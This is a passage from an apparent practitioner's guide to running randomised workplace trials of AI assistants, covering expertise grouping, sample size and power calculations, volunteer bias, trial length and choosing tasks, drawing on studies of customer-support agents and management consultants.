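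Anand and Idan's experiment gives some support for assessing subject knowledge and skill in using AI separately. On average, students who studied with ChatGPT scored 56% in the final exam, compared with 48% for the others. Students with high marks at university gained no more from ChatGPT than those with low marks. Prior knowledge of the subject made no significant difference by itself, but skill in using AI did. Students who began with little knowledge gained more than advanced students only if they were good at using AI.

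The finding needs confirmation in a workplace. The study measured exam results rather than finished work, and 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. The students were learning about language models, so it is hard to separate their knowledge of the subject from their knowledge of the tool. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers measured AI skill, first listing a self-assessment in the initial survey and later explaining that they inferred the skill from behaviour.

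As a remedy, the researchers also gave some of the less knowledgeable students a one-off guide to the topics, with a suggested order. These students scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for similar students with ChatGPT alone, but the difference was only weakly significant. The guide seemed to help most for students with the least AI skill. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

### A procedure for setting the groups

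How an organisation groups users should depend on the decision it has to make. If it is deciding who should get a licence next year, it should group them by something it already knows about every employee, such as job, grade or tenure, because it cannot allocate licences by a test that most staff have never taken. If it is making decisions about training, it should group them by AI skill. Subject knowledge matters most for rules on checking, such as whether a senior colleague has to read a trainee's AI-drafted letters. A call centre that wants new recruits to become productive sooner should group by tenure and keep past performance as a second measure.

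Organisers should measure expertise before anyone gets a licence and keep people in their original groups for the whole trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the AI system broke down, agents who had used it for some months still handled chats faster than before they had it, although the estimates were noisy. Someone who starts as a novice may therefore not be one by the end. If analysts moved the fastest improvers into the expert group halfway through, they would also move the assistant's effect on those people into that group's results.

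Evaluators also have to record the cut-off between groups before the trial. A 15-question test can divide people into two groups in 15 different places, and an analyst who tries them all will probably find one where the assistant appears to help one group much more than the other. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, registered their cut-off before running their experiment, counting people as highly educated if they had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after school. This suited Argentina, where university admission is open and many people enrol but complete little of their course. They later checked that other reasonable cut-offs gave similar results.

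Published cut-offs for AI skill should be used with caution. In the 12-question test, scores of 4 and 11 mark roughly the bottom and top 15% of German-speaking adults, but nobody has shown that either cut-off predicts how well people work with an assistant. In a firm of data analysts, almost everyone might score above the national median, so the firm would do better to split its staff at its own median, provided it does so before seeing any trial results.

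The number of groups a trial can support depends on the number of people in it. A trial of 400 people that uses all four boxes of the table above, and splits each into a licensed and a comparison group, has an average of 50 people in each of its eight parts. In practice the boxes will not be equal. If only one employee in ten is a specialist who is also good with AI, that box holds 40 people, 20 of whom have a licence. Most trials of a few hundred people can support two groups, or at most three. Alibaba could use five because it had almost 6,000 agents. Whatever the number of groups, the organisers should keep the original scores, which contain more information than the labels.

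Finally, the organisers should try the test on 30 to 50 people who will not take part in the trial. If nearly everyone gets full marks, the questions are too easy. If scores are unrelated to the quality of people's work, as judged by two senior colleagues, the test is not measuring expertise. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, so this check can identify a useless test but cannot distinguish a fair one from a good one.

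Some people will try to do badly if they think weak performers get a licence, or try to inflate their score if they think their manager will see it. Anand and Idan did not tell their students what the test was for. An employer can be more open by promising not to show managers the scores and explaining that a lottery decides who gets a licence within each group.

### What misclassification does to the result

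Putting people in the wrong group makes a real difference between groups look smaller. Suppose the assistant saves true novices 40 minutes a day and true experts 10, a difference of 30 minutes. If 20% of the people in each group belong in the other, the "novices" will save on average 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 minutes, and the "experts" 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16. The trial finds a difference of 18 minutes. In general,

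observed difference = true difference × (1 − *p* − *q*),

where *p* is the share of labelled novices who are really experts and *q* is the share of labelled experts who are really novices. When half of each group is in the wrong place, the difference disappears.

The correlations above give an idea of how much this matters. The next table assumes that the organisers split people at the median and that scores follow a bell curve. For the two self-ratings, it treats the objective test results as people's true expertise. For the 12-question test, it uses the published reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean no random error.

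| How the trial sorts people | People on the wrong side of the median | What a true 30-minute difference looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating of AI skill (correlation 0.055) | 48% | 1 minute |
| Self-rating of subject knowledge, among students (correlation 0.71) | 25% | 15 minutes |
| 12-question AI test (reliability 0.71) | 18% | 19 minutes |

Sorting staff by how good they think they are with AI may be little better than sorting them at random. A firm that does this will probably report that the assistant helps everyone equally, but only because the questionnaire failed to separate experts from novices. Even sorting by an objective test shrinks the measured difference between the groups by about a third, from 30 minutes to 19. A trial needs about two and a half times as many people to detect a 19-minute difference as reliably as a 30-minute one.

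The formula holds only if the errors are unrelated to how much people gain. If overconfident staff call themselves experts and also accept whatever the assistant writes, the "expert" group will look worse than real experts would. Such errors can make a difference appear where none exists, or reverse a real one.

### Who gained most

The most influential evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The assistant suggested replies during chats with small American businesses about problems such as payroll and tax. It used GPT-3, a language model several generations behind those of 2026, with further training on the firm's own chats that gave extra weight to those of the firm's best agents. Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter.

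Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Those in the lowest fifth for past performance improved by 36%, while those in the top fifth showed no significant change. With the assistant, the best agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Gains also fell with tenure, even among agents with similar past performance. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with over a year's service gained nothing. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

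The researchers' explanation is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else, who had more to learn from them. Managers decided who got it and when, so the researchers mostly compared changes over time. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave reassuringly similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the workers given licences with everyone else.

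Alibaba's randomised trial in January and February 2024 covered 5,940 agents. Among those in the lowest fifth for past ratings, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by an estimated 0.81 points out of 5 and shortened chats by about 6%. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. The weakest agents used the assistant's suggestions in 39% of chats and the strongest in 18%.

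These figures may overstate the contrast. Among licensed agents in the lowest fifth, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98 after the assistant arrived, a rise of almost the same size as the estimated effect. The published tables show no separate time trend for each fifth, so some of the improvement at the bottom and the decline at the top may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to move back towards the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it, since strong agents improved as well as weak ones.

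Measures other than ratings also indicate that the assistant harmed Alibaba's best agents. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top fifth spent about 27% more time away from a given chat when they used the assistant, although that estimate is only weakly significant. They also replied 9% more slowly, and more of their customers returned within ten minutes. The researchers think the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well. The agents may not have noticed, since 61% of the 93 top-ranked agents who replied to an anonymous survey five months later agreed that the assistant had improved their service.

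None of Alibaba's agents had been in the job for a year, and their average tenure was about four months. The "top performers" were therefore the best of the beginners, and the trial provides no evidence about staff with ten years' experience. Most workplaces have a milder form of this problem, because employers hire people with similar qualifications for similar jobs. To avoid it, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45 and with widely different levels of education, and ran their experiment online between September and November 2025.

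Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had help from an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The highly educated group outperformed the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations without the assistant, but by only 0.14 with it. Both groups did better with the assistant, but the less educated improved more, by 1.24 standard deviations compared with 0.83.

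Part of the explanation is that the assistant did much of the work, so people who relied on it heavily got good results even if they put in little effort. In a follow-up without AI, the less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but they still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the highly educated participants who had used it. The chat records also suggest that highly educated people used the assistant somewhat better, for instance by giving it more detail. An employer who saw only the assisted work would think the groups nearly equal and miss the gap that remains without the assistant.

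A trial can measure whether an assistant narrows the gap between groups only if the groups perform differently on the task without it. Cruces and colleagues mention a British study in which more educated people did no better than others even without AI, so there was no gap for the assistant to close.

### When experts gain as much or more

However, Cruces and colleagues list several studies in which stronger or more experienced people benefited more. Among over 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to the experienced ones. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received business advice from an AI assistant saw no change in revenue or profit on average, because those who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. In a university debating competition, AI helped the better debaters most.

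The kind of job does not explain the disagreement. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found larger gains among the less experienced, the opposite of what the 160,000-person study found. The experiments assigned access to AI at random, while the larger study may partly reflect how experienced people chose to use it, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

A better explanation is who has to judge the output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, reviews both sets of results and finds that weaker users caught up where the AI either supplied expertise they lacked or did tasks it was reliably good at. The customer-support assistant, trained on the best agents' chats, is an example. Where users had to decide which answers to trust, the weaker ones fell further behind or did worse than without AI. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose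 among open-ended suggestions, which takes business sense that the struggling entrepreneurs presumably lacked. An experiment with management consultants found both patterns, depending on whether the task was within the model's abilities.

*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy, 2026) reports the same difficulty from interviews with 14 IT professionals. One could build bots with AI in programming languages he did not know, but others stressed that someone without the basics cannot tell whether an answer is right. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how often beginners miss mistakes, but they illustrate how an assistant can help beginners produce work they cannot check.

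Task complexity also matters when comparing novices with experts. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by the knowledge they need, the clarity of their goals, how much their parts depend on one another and how much context they require. It classifies a task as complex if it is demanding in at least three of these respects. In the studies it reviews, novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones was mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. The common belief that AI helps beginners most therefore rests largely on tasks where the assistant can produce a finished answer, and some of the gain may come from people submitting that answer unchanged.

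So far, the task seems to matter more than the generation of the model. Weaker workers gained most with GPT-3 in 2020–21, with Alibaba's own Qwen models in early 2024 and with GPT-4.1 in late 2025. But better models can do more tasks reliably, so some tasks where expert judgement used to help should become tasks that anyone can complete. A beginner with an assistant from late 2026 may therefore improve on work where an assistant from two years earlier would have made them do worse. None of these trials has followed the same tasks across several generations of model to test this.

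Before its own trial, an organisation can use this distinction to sort the main tasks by whether a user must judge the assistant's answer. A claims team might separate standard acknowledgement letters from disputed claims, and record in advance that it expects newcomers to gain most on the letters and experienced staff to gain most on the disputes. If newcomers gain most on both, either the assistant handles disputes better than the team expected or the team's markers are missing mistakes.

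## Choosing participants, numbers and duration

Once an employer has defined its expertise groups, it must decide whom to invite, how many people it needs and how long to run the trial. Suppose it has 4,000 staff, made up of 1,600 novices (40%), 1,600 intermediate staff (40%) and 800 experts (20%). It can pay for 300 licences, so it wants 600 participants, half of them in the comparison group.

### From the staff list to the two groups

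The employer first randomly selects people to invite from each expertise group, so that each group supplies a planned number of participants (*stratified sampling*). It then randomly chooses which participants get a licence, again separately within each group (*stratified randomisation*).

1. List everyone eligible. Leave out people who will retire or go on long leave before the trial ends, and people who hardly do the work in question. In Microsoft's 66-firm experiment, only 2,525 of the 7,137 workers had used Word regularly beforehand, so Dillon and colleagues could measure the effect on documents much less precisely than the effect on email.
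2. Sort the list by expertise group, using scores or records from before the trial.
3. Draw within each group. Give every name a random number and invite people in that order until 200 in each group have agreed. If a quarter of those invited decline, this takes about 267 invitations per group, which is one novice in six but one expert in three.
4. Take the baseline measurements, then assign licences by lot within each group, 100 with and 100 without.
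5. Record refusals, with the date, the person's expertise group and the reason if they give one.

People should agree to take part and complete the baseline survey before the second draw, which decides who gets a licence. Otherwise some people who miss out on a licence will drop out, and the comparison group will lose its most enthusiastic members. Anyone who leaves after the draw stays on record in the group they were assigned to.

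If 40% of the invited experts decline, the results cover only experts who were willing to take part. Inviting more experts makes up the numbers, but the people added are also willing participants. The organisers can compare refusers with participants using personnel records, and can ask refusers one optional question, such as whether they have used an AI assistant in the past month. The answers give some idea of whether sceptics or heavy users are staying away.

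Some comparison staff will use other AI tools during the trial. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit this without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding the data would bring back selection bias, so it is better to keep the data and report how many people admitted it.

Stratifying the second draw matters more in small trials. Without it, the licensed group would typically include between 89 and 111 of the 200 experts, which does little harm. In a trial of 60 people with 20 experts, the licensed group could include from 6 to 14 of them. Bruhn and McKenzie, in *In Pursuit of Balance*, compared randomisation methods by simulation and found that they perform similarly in samples of 300 or more. In smaller samples, and for outcomes that change little over time, stratification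 and pairing similar people before the draw worked best. An employer that wants a separate result for its 200 experts is working with a small sample, so it should stratify.

### Volunteers and people drawn by lot

Volunteers are convenient participants because they answer surveys and forgive early faults, but they may benefit more from the assistant than staff drawn at random would. Suppose 900 of the 4,000 staff ask for a licence, and the employer chooses 600 of them as participants and gives licences to a random half. The comparison between the two halves is fair, but it holds only for volunteers. If the assistant saves volunteers 25 minutes a day and would save everyone else 10, the trial will find a saving of about 25 minutes, while licences for the whole workforce would save an average of 13. The 25-minute figure is the right one for an employer that intends to license only the people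 who ask.

As a compromise, the Department for Business and Trade chose about 70% of its participants from volunteers and 30% by lot. Volunteers had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence. Staff drawn by lot returned only 54 (18%) of the 300 diaries that the department analysed. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to weight the results. But a comparison of 54 people with 246 would usually detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The drawn staff who returned a diary were probably also keener than those who did not.

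A mixed scheme also estimates the effect on the whole workforce less precisely than its total size suggests. Suppose the employer takes 420 volunteers and draws 180 people from the 3,100 who did not volunteer, then assigns licences at random within each group. The 180 have to represent 77.5% of the staff, so the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is about twice what it would be if the employer had drawn all 600 from the full staff list. Reversing the proportions, with 180 volunteers and 420 drawn, raises the variance by only 3%. An employer that has to please its enthusiasts can therefore include them with little loss of precision, as long as they are a minority of the participants.

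### Managers, and people who want to keep their licence

Managers can influence who takes part in a trial even when licences are assigned at random. The firms in Microsoft's experiment chose their own participants, some from a single department and others from across the company. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues explain in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out because participants had only a 50% chance of a licence. If those workers had the most to gain, the results understate the effect on the people a firm would license first. But firms may also have picked people likely to be early enthusiasts, which would bias the results upward.

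An employer can deal with this openly by licensing priority staff first and leaving them out of the draw. The trial then gives no result for those staff, but managers have no reason to interfere with the draw. Microsoft's experiment allowed something similar, since each firm could buy up to 300 licences and had to allocate at least 50 by lot.

Managers also affect how much people use the assistant. Users in the Department for Business and Trade reported using Copilot less when their colleagues and line managers were hesitant about it. In Microsoft's experiment, the firm someone worked for explained 26% of the variation in how often licence holders used Copilot, while their own work habits before the trial explained 12%. The researchers could not observe the reasons, but suggest training and management practices as possible ones. The trial team should therefore brief managers before the licences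 go out. It should also send the invitations itself and not tell managers which staff declined, so that nobody joins just to please theirs.

Reluctance to give up an assistant can also distort recruitment. The Department for Business and Trade's users were generally disappointed to lose their licences, and some, especially people with disabilities, found it hard to readjust. Staff who already depend on an AI tool may refuse to join a trial that could take it away, as METR found with its programmers. Comparison staff should therefore keep the tools they already have, and the employer can put them on a waiting list with a fixed date for receiving a licence.

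The employer should also announce before the trial how it will allocate licences afterwards, and that nobody's answers will affect their chances of getting one. Some organisations reassign licences that people do not use. Doing this during a trial encourages staff to open the assistant just to keep it, and means that the employer no longer chooses licence holders at random.

### The smallest effect a trial can find

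The *smallest detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would usually find, where "usually" conventionally means four times out of five. With *n* people in the licensed group and *n* in the comparison group,

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of trials would produce a significant estimate. Making the effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises that share to 80%.

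With 300 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/300) = 0.23 standard deviations. Workers in Microsoft's experiment spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email beforehand, with a standard deviation of 6.8 hours, so 0.23 standard deviations is about 1.6 hours a week. Access to Copilot saved them 1.3 hours a week. A trial of 600 people could therefore easily miss a saving that Microsoft detected with more than 6,000.

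A baseline measurement can solve this problem. If each person's email time before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with their email time during it, the baseline accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance between people. Adjusting for it multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.71, which reduces it to 0.16 standard deviations, or 1.1 hours. Nearly doubling the number of participants would have the same effect. The UK government's guidance recommends baseline data partly for this reason. Gathering the data can take very little work. For example, Dillon and colleagues used at least four months of records that Microsoft's software had already collected.

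The same formula gives the number of people needed to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations, which is about 15.7/*d*² in each group. For 0.1 standard deviations, that is 1,570 in each group, or 3,140 in total, more than three-quarters of the 4,000 staff.

These figures assume that everyone supplies data. If only 48% of licence holders and 27% of unlicensed staff answered, as in the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 300 people in each group would yield 144 and 81 answers, and the smallest detectable effect would rise from 0.23 to 0.39. A trial of 200 people with full data could detect an effect of about the same size. Missing answers can also bias the results.

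Low use increases the number of participants needed even more. Dillon and colleagues estimate that Copilot saved people who used it in at least half the weeks 3.6 hours of email a week, but the average saving across everyone offered a licence was 1.3 hours. The sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting the smaller saving takes nearly eight times as many people. Training that persuades more licence holders to use the assistant may cost much less than recruiting thousands more participants. A trial that includes this training measures the combined effect of the licence and the training, so the employer would have to provide the same training after the purchase to expect a similar effect.

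### Equal groups, then weights

If the employer draws its 600 participants in proportion to the workforce, it gets 240 novices, 240 intermediate staff and 120 experts. With 60 experts each in the licensed and comparison groups, it would usually detect an effect among experts only if the effect were at least 0.51 standard deviations. Drawing 200 people from each experience level lowers that minimum to 0.40.

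| What the employer wants to measure | People with a licence / without | Smallest detectable effect | With a baseline correlated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 300 / 300 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Effect in one expertise group of 200 | 100 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Effect on experts in a proportional sample | 60 / 60 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Difference in effect between two groups of 200 | 100 / 100 in each | 0.56 | 0.40 |

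Equal groups make experts a third of the participants, although they are only a fifth of the staff. The analysts correct for this by weighting each group's result by its share of the workforce:

overall effect = 0.4 × novices + 0.4 × intermediate + 0.2 × experts.

If the assistant saves these groups 30, 20 and 5 minutes a day, the weighted average is 21 minutes. A plain average over the participants would be about 18 minutes and would understate what the employer would gain from licensing everyone.

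Weighting makes the overall estimate slightly less precise. The variance of each group's estimate is proportional to 1/200, and weights are squared in a variance, so the variance of the weighted total is proportional to (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²)/200 = 0.0018. For a proportional sample of 600, the figure is 1/600, or 0.00167. The variance is therefore 8% higher, as if the trial had lost 44 of its 600 participants, and the smallest detectable overall effect rises from 0.23 to 0.24. The much more precise result for experts justifies this small loss. A proportional sample is better for an employer that doesn't need separate results for each group.

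### Why a difference between groups needs so many people

The last row of the table concerns whether the assistant helps one group more than another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, explains why trials so often fail to answer this question. Suppose a trial has *N* participants, half novices and half experts, and half of each group gets a licence. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome.

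The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each over *N*/2 people, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction is the effect on novices minus the effect on experts. It involves four averages, each over *N*/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the overall effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A trial of 600 can detect an overall effect of 0.23 standard deviations, but detecting an interaction half that size would take 9,600 people, more than twice the employer's whole staff.

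Running the smaller trial is a bad idea, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does find a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too big.

The factor of 16 depends on how much the groups differ. It applies if the assistant saves novices 25 minutes and experts 15, because the interaction (10 minutes) is then half the overall effect (20 minutes). If it saves them 30 and 10, the interaction is as large as the overall effect, and the trial needs only four times as many people as it does for the overall effect. If it saves them 40 and 0, the trial needs no extra people. The customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond were closer to this last case, since the weakest gained a lot and the strongest had no detectable gain. But putting people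 in the wrong groups removes much of this advantage. If 20% of each group belong in the other, savings of 40 and 0 minutes look like 32 and 8, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people as it does for the overall effect.

An employer that cannot recruit enough people should report each group's effect with its confidence interval. A common mistake is to conclude that the assistant helps novices more because the result is significant for novices but not for experts. If the assistant helps two groups of 200 equally, by 0.4 standard deviations, each group has an 80% chance of a significant result, so there is a 32% chance that exactly one group will have one.

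### Assigning licences by team

If the employer assigns licences to whole teams to limit spillover, it has to multiply the number of participants by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of participants per team and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between teams. With ρ = 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers. With ρ = 1, they are identical and each team counts as one person.

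If the 600 participants work in 60 teams of ten and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the trial provides as much information as 316 people who received licences individually. The smallest detectable effect rises from 0.23 to 0.32. With 20 teams of 30, the factor is 3.9 and the smallest detectable effect is 0.45. Recruiting more teams is better than adding people to the same teams, because at ρ = 0.1, 20 teams can never provide more information than 200 independent people, however large the teams are.

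The employer can estimate ρ from its baseline records, for example by checking how much of the variation in weekly email hours lies between teams. Since each team is assigned as a whole, the employer cannot randomise within expertise groups, but it can sort the teams by size and share of novices and randomise within those categories. Researchers often stratify out of concern for balance, according to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, and the concern is greater with few teams.

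### How long the trial should run

People use a new assistant more at first because they are curious or have just attended training. In Microsoft's experiment, 55% of the people assigned a licence used Copilot in the first week, but about 37% did in a typical week of the last two months. An employer that ended its trial after a month and multiplied usage by 12 would overstate annual use.

Early excitement looks larger when an employer counts daily users rather than weekly ones. At the Department for Business and Trade, daily use of Copilot peaked at 50% of licence holders on 8 October 2024, compared with an average of 30% on working days over the three-month pilot. The share using it at least once a week hardly moved, averaging 64% and peaking at 68%. Many people seem to have kept using Copilot but on fewer days. Interviewees tended to say they used it more as the pilot went on, so organisers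 should not rely on people's memories to decide whether use has settled.

Some effects stabilise sooner than usage does. Microsoft's participants spent less time on email from the first month onwards. Large meetings increased only at the start, probably because many were training sessions about Copilot. An early measurement can therefore include the extra time spent introducing the tool as well as its benefits.

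A longer trial gives participants more time to learn to use the assistant. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners with generative AI to show little gain, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. This is only one interviewee's opinion, but it suggests that a short trial may underestimate how much the assistant could help the employer's novices. However, a longer trial also gives the supplier more time to change the model and the comparison group more time to find other AI tools. If a six-month trial takes another six months to report, the results also describe a product that is a year old. Analysts can shorten the reporting delay by writing their calculations and testing them on the baseline data while the trial runs.

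Seasonal work does not bias a randomised comparison, but it limits how far the result applies. An accounts department that tests an assistant from October to December, in the run-up to year end, cannot assume the same saving in July. Holiday weeks add little information. Dillon and colleagues dropped the weeks ending 29 December 2023 and 5 January 2024 because everyone was working less.

Running a trial for more weeks is not a substitute for recruiting more people. Microsoft's trial collected 375,642 weekly observations of email replies from 7,137 workers, but 50 weeks of data from one worker still describe only that worker's habits. More weeks help by averaging out each person's unusual ones, but the differences between people remain and limit the precision of the results.

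If the employer with 4,000 staff is considering a contract of several years, it could reasonably give participants licences for six months. It could treat the first two months as settling in, report them separately and base the main estimate on the other four. It should fix these dates before the trial so that nobody can later choose the months that look best. If it has to decide within three months, it can still measure the time saved on a frequent task such as email, but it will learn little about whether people keep using the assistant or how much novices eventually gain.

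## Choosing the tasks and marking the work

To find out whether an assistant makes people faster or better at their work, organisers must decide which work to time and mark. They can write tasks for everyone to do, ask users to keep a diary of their own tasks, or reuse jobs the organisation has already finished.

### Three sources of tasks

| Source | Comparability | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | High: everyone gets the same material, instructions and mark scheme | Low: the work is invented, short and often done under observation |
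| Diary of users' own tasks | Low: everyone's tasks differ, and nobody does the same task without the assistant | High: the work is real, although people forget or leave out some of it |
| Past work | Fairly high: everyone can get the same cases, and the organisation knows how they ended | Medium: the cases are real, but participants lack the background that the original author had |

If 100 licensed staff and 100 colleagues without licences summarise the same two reports, a difference in time or marks cannot come from one group having harder reports. However, people given a set task and the assistant nearly always use it, while many licence holders ignore it for weeks. Set tasks therefore measure the assistant's effect on people who use it, and probably overstate the effect of a licence on the average employee.

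A diary covers work that the organisers would not have thought of. But "drafting a report" may mean a paragraph for one user and forty pages for another, and users have to guess how long the job would have taken without the assistant.

A complaints team could reuse past work by drawing 50 closed complaints at random, removing the names and asking participants to answer them again. The sample would contain roughly the real mix of easy and hard cases. The organisers must ensure that the assistant cannot find the original replies, since Copilot searches every file the user can open. If the material is public, the model may also have been trained on it. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo (2026, *Counting the Bandages*) avoided this problem by using company filings from after the models' training data ended.

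A good approach is to start with a short diary to learn which tasks are common, then set tasks of those kinds or draw them from past work.

### Choosing the set tasks

Four to six tasks are usually enough if they cover different kinds of work and include some that the assistant is likely to get wrong. A city council's complaints department might choose these:

| Kind of work | Routine task | Task with a catch |
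|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Summarise a ten-page report for a manager | Summarise two reports that give different figures for the same year |
| Writing | Answer a simple complaint | Answer a complaint that relies on a repealed rule |
| Analysis | Count last year's complaints by district | Do the same with a spreadsheet that lists some complaints twice |

The organisers can find out which tasks contain a real catch by giving each one to the assistant about ten times, with a simple request, and marking the answers. They should repeat this just before the trial and after any change of model, because an update may make a difficult task easy.

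Another method is to plant the errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes five office-style projects, three of which contained mistakes that the researchers had put into the AI's plan or draft. The organisers then know exactly what people should catch, and updates to the assistant can't remove the errors. Planted errors show how well people check, but not how often the real assistant makes mistakes.

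An average over all the tasks means little, because it depends on how many tasks with a catch the organisers include. Suppose the assistant saves 20 minutes on routine tasks and adds 10 minutes to those with a catch. The average saving is 5 minutes if half the tasks have a catch, but 17 minutes if one in ten does. It is better to report each task separately, or to weight the tasks by how often they occur in real work.

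The tasks also have to suit every expertise group. If only experts can do a task, the trial will show whether the assistant can do it for novices, but not whether it helps them with work they would normally be given. Experts will look slow at a task that only junior staff do, such as entering cases in a particular database, because they are out of practice. A pilot of each task with about ten people from each group, without the assistant, will show whether nearly everyone gets full marks or nearly everyone fails.

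The business problem that Cruces and colleagues set in Argentina needed no specialist or company knowledge, because the materials contained everything participants needed. Less educated participants could do it, but the two education groups still scored differently. Scores also varied among people with the assistant, which left room to measure further improvement. However, such a task leaves out the knowledge that makes an experienced employee valuable. An organisation can still give marks for some of that knowledge. For example, a novice can earn marks for answering every point in a complaint, while only someone experienced may earn the marks for noticing that the customer is owed compensation they have not asked for.

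Participants also need a reason to make an effort. Cruces and colleagues paid people according to performance, but ranked them only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, so those without the assistant did not compete with those who had it.

### The consultants' experiment

The best-known experiment to include a task the model was likely to get wrong took place at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, in spring 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants, about 7% of those at the firm without management duties. The model was GPT-4, the most capable one available at the time. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training course on writing prompts.

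The researchers use the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what a model does well and what it does badly, which people find hard to predict. They designed tasks on both sides of it with the firm's senior staff, then tested and revised them several times. The 385 consultants given tasks inside the frontier had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and work through 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release and an article outline.

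The other 373 had a task outside it, which the researchers adapted from a case the firm used in job interviews. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet of sales figures looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. Someone who only gave GPT-4 the instructions and the material would get the wrong recommendation.

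On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. Those who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 43% and those in the top half by 17%. These two gains are measured against the consultants' own scores on a different task without GPT-4, not against a comparison group. Some of the bottom half's gain may be regression to the mean, and a one-point gain is a larger percentage of a low score than of a high one. The difference between 43% and 17% therefore probably exaggerates how much more the weaker consultants gained.

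On the brand task, the consultants with AI were faster and more often wrong:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The group with training did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was only weakly significant. GPT-4 also did not narrow the gap between stronger and weaker consultants on this task, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

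Lijo proposes weighing time against errors by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of faulty results. Without training, people using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes per task, but their share of wrong recommendations rose by 13.9 points. That is 6.8/0.139, or about 49 minutes saved for each additional wrong recommendation, so GPT-4 saves time overall only if a wrong recommendation takes less than 49 minutes to put right. With training, the figure is 47 minutes. Putting right advice to a chief executive about the wrong brand would surely take far longer.

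Lijo also points out that nobody knows why the consultants missed the mistakes. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much or thought an experiment was not worth much checking. A trial could distinguish these explanations by telling some participants how often the assistant gets the task wrong, or by making the consequences of mistakes more serious for some of them.

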